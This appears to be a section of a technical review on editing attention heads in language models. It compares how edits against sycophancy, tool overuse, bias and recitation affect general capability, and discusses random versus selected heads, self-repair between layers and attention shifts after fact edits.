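An edit can leave mathematics and fluency intact and still change the targeted behavior more than intended. He et al. tested this for unnecessary tool calls, in which a model calls an external tool for a question it could have answered itself. One of their baselines, SADI-Head, multiplies the outputs of up to eight attention heads by a factor of 5 to 80 at the last token of the prompt.

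In Llama-3.2-3B, SADI-Head cut unnecessary tool calls from 100% to 5.8%, but it also cut necessary calls from 98.3% to 11.5%, so the model almost stopped using tools. The share of correct decisions fell from 63.2% to 41.1%. HeadEdit cut unnecessary calls to 68.3% and necessary ones to 86.6%, and it raised the share of correct decisions to 67.0%. The search for SADI-Head's settings tested no factor between 1 and 5, so a milder version might have done better.

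Their sycophancy test had no such counterpart, because the user was wrong in every case. A model that ignored all objections would have scored very well. Pinpoint tuning did badly in the opposite case, in which the user corrects a real mistake.

### What the main experiments measured

The table lists the costs that researchers reported for the edited models themselves.

| Edit | Costs measured | Main gaps |
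|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint tuning | KL divergence, StrategyQA, GSM8K, HumanEval | Perplexity; over-correction, except indirectly |
| Inference-time intervention | Loss and KL divergence on web text, MMLU, TriviaQA, informativeness | Mathematics, programming |
| LoFiT | MMLU, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, informativeness | Perplexity, mathematics, programming |
| ThinkEdit | Mathematics, length of reasoning | Perplexity, programming, knowledge, conversation |
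| Soteria | MMLU, TruthfulQA | Refusal of harmless requests, quality of text in each language |
| Pruning against bias | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Knowledge, reasoning, programming |
| Learned gates against recitation | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, LAMBADA | Factual recall, reasoning |
| Removing refusal suppression heads | None | Reasoning, knowledge, refusal of harmless requests |
| Keel's attention edits | Six image benchmarks | Perplexity, KL divergence, programming, text-only knowledge |

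None of these experiments reports testing retrieval from a long prompt. The pruning studies relied mainly on perplexity, which hardly changed in the spectral study. Because the tests differ so much, a claim that head edits do little harm to general capability means something different in almost every row.

### A minimum test

For an edit against sycophancy, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. The target behaviour on new questions, first with the wording used to build the edit and then with a different system prompt and a different kind of pressure. In SmolLM3-3B, the harm from tuning 32 heads appeared only under the second system prompt.
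2. Cases where the user is right to object, in equal number.
3. Perplexity on text unrelated to the editing data, and tail perplexity and n-gram entropy for answers of several hundred words. A person should also read some of the answers.
4. All of GSM8K and a programming test, with written-out solutions and a count of problems lost and gained.
5. A long-context test in which the model has to keep several names and values apart.
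6. The same edit on several random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer and the same training settings, followed by all the tests above.

One random set is not enough for the last item, because results can vary as widely between draws as they did in Alam's replication.

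## Does it matter which heads are edited?

Researchers who edit a few selected heads often credit their choice of heads when the model keeps its general ability. Testing that claim requires making the same edit to randomly chosen heads and comparing how much general ability the model loses in each case. The two main fine-tuning papers include random heads, but their measurements are mostly of how well the edit worked, rather than of this loss.

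### Training random heads

Chen and colleagues repeated pinpoint tuning in Llama-2-13B on five random sets of 64 heads. The table shows percentages, with standard deviations over the five sets.

| Measure | Original | 64 random heads | 64 selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.08 | 60.11 ± 7.37 | 71.92 |
| Truthfulness | 18.89 | 74.05 ± 4.73 | 86.72 |
| Accuracy before the challenge | 48.96 | 49.49 ± 0.36 | 46.99 |
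| Accuracy after the challenge | 30.34 | 45.90 ± 1.44 | 47.55 |

Editing random heads instead of the selected ones produced 81% of the gain in truthfulness and 90% of the gain in accuracy after a challenge. Overlap between the two sets can't explain this, since a random 64 of the model's 1,600 heads will include only two or three of the selected heads on average.

Truthfulness was almost 13 points higher with the heads selected by path patching than with random heads. Editing 64 random heads gave a score between those for the top 16 (69.00%) and the top 32 (76.77%), so editing selected heads needed at most half as many heads to reach the same truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that random heads give unstable results, but they don't report how much the results vary for selected heads, and a random set one standard deviation below average would still reach 69%.

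The only side effect measured in this comparison is the change in first-answer accuracy. Editing random heads left accuracy intact, while editing the selected heads lowered it by 2 points. Chen and colleagues give no GSM8K, HumanEval or KL figures for random heads. Their control shows that selecting heads makes the edit more effective, but not that it reduces side effects.

Yin and colleagues ran a similar control for LoFiT, training offsets on about 3% of the heads in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was:

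| How the heads were chosen | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| At random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| The layer with the most accurate probe | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |
| Largest trained offsets | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Heads with the most accurate probes | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| LoFiT's scale vectors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

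Random heads achieved 89% of LoFiT's average gain. Selection mattered most on TruthfulQA and hardly at all on CLUTRR.

Selecting heads by a poor method can work worse than selecting them at random. In Llama-2-13B, choosing heads by layer, which put all the offsets into a single layer, gave 31.5% on TruthfulQA, barely above the unedited model's 29.1%. Random heads gave 54.3%. Drawing the same number of heads from every layer also worked less well than drawing them freely.

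Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for one task on heads that LoFiT had selected for another. On TruthfulQA this lowered the score by up to 10 points, and in Llama-2-13B heads from another task could do worse than random ones. Results on MQuAKE also depended on using its own heads, but results on CLUTRR did not. The sets selected for different tasks overlapped only slightly, and in the Llama models they were concentrated in different layers. LoFiT's selection is therefore specific to the task and doesn't just pick out heads that are easy to train. Heads from another task may do worse than random ones because they cluster in layers that don't suit the new task, whereas a random set is spread across most of the network.

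Editing random heads probably works because every head writes to the same residual stream, and training can change what a head writes. Useful information is also spread across many heads. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a classifier reading 20 random heads in a robot-control model reached 82.5% accuracy. Singh and colleagues also improved performance on several tasks by rotating every head in half the layers, without searching for relevant ones.

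The choice of weights can matter more when the edit is small. In Syed's repair of looping, editing randomly chosen weights worked almost as well as editing selected ones when the edit was large, but had almost no effect when it was small.

### Where fact edits work

Research on inserting facts into MLPs has also found that an edit can succeed in many places. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit. The study used causal tracing, which adds noise to the words naming the subject so that the model no longer produces the fact. The method then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

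Hase and colleagues compared these scores with how well ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP, inserted false answers for 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J got right. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing score raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held in harder cases, with tracing explaining at most another 3.2% of the variance across several editing methods and goals. These goals included erasing a fact, which is closer to removing an unwanted behaviour. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit elsewhere can override the stored version. They tested only MLP layers, so the result is a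 reason for caution about head selection, not direct evidence against it.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, also measured the damage from teaching 1,000 facts to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to one location at a time. Llama-3-8B had 160 locations, five in each of its 32 layers: the whole layer, all the attention matrices, the whole MLP, and each of two MLP matrices.

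Training almost any location taught the model the facts nearly perfectly, but the locations differed in how much general ability the model kept, as measured by GSM8K, MMLU and a translation test. Training a single MLP matrix did the least harm, especially in later layers. Training larger modules or early layers made the model better at answering reworded questions about the new facts. The best location was an MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B, but in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

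This is good evidence that the location of an edit can affect how much general capability the model loses, even when it hardly affects whether the edit succeeds. The number of weights doesn't fully explain the difference. In Llama-3-8B, training a single MLP matrix (58.7 million weights) was safer than training a layer's attention matrices (41.9 million together). Yang and colleagues did not train individual heads, so it remains unknown whether heads within a layer differ in the same way.

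The training procedure also affected how much general ability the model kept. Earlier fact-editing work trained on each fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next. When Yang and colleagues instead made repeated passes over all the facts, while editing the same location, one method's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and its general-ability score rose from 28.3 to 39.3. Updating on several facts at once preserved even more general ability.

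### Why removal is different

The choice of heads matters much more when heads are removed than when they are trained, because removal can only take away what a head already does and training can give it a new function.

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) shows that the choice of heads mattered in a model that reasons about images. The researchers scored 128 heads by how much of their attention to the image fell on the region containing the answer, without using the model's accuracy to choose heads. Removing the four highest-scoring heads lowered average accuracy on three visual tests from 74.1% to 60.3%, while removing four random heads lowered it only to 73.5%.

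*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified small sets of attention heads whose removal badly damages one task but largely spares unrelated ones. The effect of scaling a head can also depend on which head is chosen. In Qwen3.5-2B, amplifying one head raised accuracy, while amplifying its neighbour lowered it.

The difference between removing random and selected heads also depends on how many are removed. Removing four random heads usually does little harm, but removing most of GPT-2-XL's heads at random ruined its fluency, while removing the same number of selected heads did not. Selection matters less when a behaviour depends on much of the network, as GPT-2-XL's recitation of its training text seems to.

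Someone who trains heads can therefore treat localisation as a way to need fewer of them. Someone who removes heads can't do without it.

### Three explanations for a low cost

An edit to a few heads could do little damage for three reasons. The heads may do little besides the target behaviour, the edit may change few weights, or the edit may barely change what the model does on ordinary text, regardless of which weights it changes or how many.

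The DARE result showed that changing few weights is not enough to preserve general capability. The idea that small changes in behaviour preserve it fits more of the evidence, including the small losses from whole-network LoRA and from full fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Inference-time intervention is an exception, because it changed LLaMA-7B's predictions a lot and still raised its MMLU score.

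These explanations are compatible. Editing the right heads might reach the target with a smaller change, which would make selection useful even if the size of the change determines the damage.

An experiment to separate them would train Llama-2-13B on the same sycophancy data in four ways:

- the 64 selected heads
- at least five random sets of 64, with the same number per layer and none of the selected heads
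- LoRA on the whole network, with the same number of trained weights
- full fine-tuning at several low learning rates

It would save each model at several points in training and compare versions with equal truthfulness, say 75%. Otherwise, an edit could look cheap because it had achieved less. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result at equal truthfulness |
|---|---|
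| The right heads | Selected heads lose less general ability than random heads, even at the same KL divergence |
| Few weights | Selected heads, random heads and LoRA lose equally little, and full fine-tuning loses more |
| A small change in behaviour | Losses follow KL divergence, and full fine-tuning does no worse than the others at the same divergence |

Chen and colleagues already trained versions of all four and measured GSM8K scores for all except the random heads. Running GSM8K and the KL test on those five models would be an easy first step.

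### One head, several behaviours

Even a well-chosen head may affect more than one task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, show how training can produce a head that helps one task and harms another. Their simplified model learns two tasks from three signals, $U$, $V$ and $W$, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The right answer is $bV$ in task A and $aU + cW$ in task B. $U$ appears in the input for both tasks, but only task B's answer depends on it.

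The model has to give $U$ the same weight $t$ in both tasks. Once it has learned the other signals, its average squared errors are

$$E_A = t^2, \qquad E_B = (a - t)^2$$

The sum of the two errors is smallest at $t = a/2$, where both errors are 1 if $a = 2$. Removing a head that carries only $U$ sets $t$ to zero, which lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4. The head harmed task A even though training had minimized the total error. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their model, training from small random weights concentrates the conflicting signal in particular heads.

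Nguyen and colleagues also looked for such heads in three real models with about 3 billion parameters. They removed each head in turn, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tested removing every combination of up to three of them. The best combination improved performance on new questions for all 12 pairings of model and task. Most gains were below 3 points, but SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They caution that their theory does not identify the cause of these gains.

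Two behaviours can also be linked when they rely on different heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads separately for naming an object and for locating it in an image. The two lists had little overlap, but removing the naming heads still greatly reduced accuracy at locating objects, probably because the model has to identify an object before it can locate it. Checking only for overlap between the lists would miss this dependence.

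A behaviour may also be spread over too many heads for a small edit to remove it. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, looked for gender bias in BERT by learning which blocks of its attention matrices to switch off. Their training objective separated the vectors for gendered words from those for stereotyped words. With the smallest blocks, no head lost all its weights, even when Joniak and Aizawa let the remaining weights change. They suggest that the bias is spread over many heads.

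That result alone is weak evidence. A BERT head contains 192 blocks of this size, and the head counts as removed only if all of them are switched off. The test on whole heads is more informative. Switching off 58 to 93 of the 144 heads lowered a stereotype score, on which 50 means no preference, from 62.8 to between 56.0 and 58.7. It also lowered the average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 79.3 to between 71.3 and 74.3. Some block edits brought the stereotype score close to 50 but did more damage to language understanding, and a model that chooses at random would also score 50.

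### Other components compensate

The rest of the model can compensate for part of an edit's effect, which is called self-repair. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from the middle of their 7-billion-parameter model, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally suppress the most likely word suppressed it less.

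When one head compensates for the loss of another, the effects of editing each head separately don't sum to the effect of editing both. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a logit, and the second adds another 0.7 if the first is removed. Removing only the first lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing only the second lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 2, which is more than 1.3, the sum of the separate effects.

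McGrath and colleagues measured how removing whole layers affected the logit of the most likely word. They measured only that logit, so they could not tell whether the compensation also replaced other information that the missing layer had supplied. An edited model might therefore recover on the tested answer and still get worse at something else.

Layers may compensate for each other even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Changing the strength of one layer's output made the next layer adjust its correction roughly in proportion.

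They suggest that this is why steering often needs very large factors. Amplifying a head may mean overcoming the same correction, and a larger factor does more to disrupt everything else the head affects. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the source of much of the early evidence on how heads interact, so the strength of compensation measured there may not apply to newer models.

### Edits that shift attention

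An edit can also change where unedited heads attend. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies this after single-fact edits to MLPs. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J may also answer "New York" when asked about the tower's colour.

On such unrelated questions, the model preferred the true answer to the inserted one 79.7% of the time before editing with ROME and 11.9% after. A more common test, which uses questions about similar subjects such as the Louvre, missed most of this damage, with a drop from only 82.4% to 80.3%.

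The edited MLP changes the vector at the subject's last token, and some later heads then attend to that token too strongly. Copying the original model's attention weights into ten middle and upper layers made the right answers more likely again. This is good evidence that the shift in attention causes part of the damage. A large shift in a few heads predicted the errors better than the total shift across all heads.

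Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty while computing the edit. It keeps a head's attention close to the original, but only if that head attends to the subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. With this penalty, the score on unrelated questions rose from 11.9% to 27.7%, and the edit still succeeded in 99.8% of cases. Success on reworded prompts fell from 99.6% to 96.4%.

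Restraining only these heads worked better than restraining all heads, both for inserting the fact and for protecting other knowledge, at every penalty strength tested. Selecting heads therefore helped limit the side effects of an edit made elsewhere in the model. However, most of the damage remained, and the same penalty has not yet been tried on an edit to the attention heads themselves.
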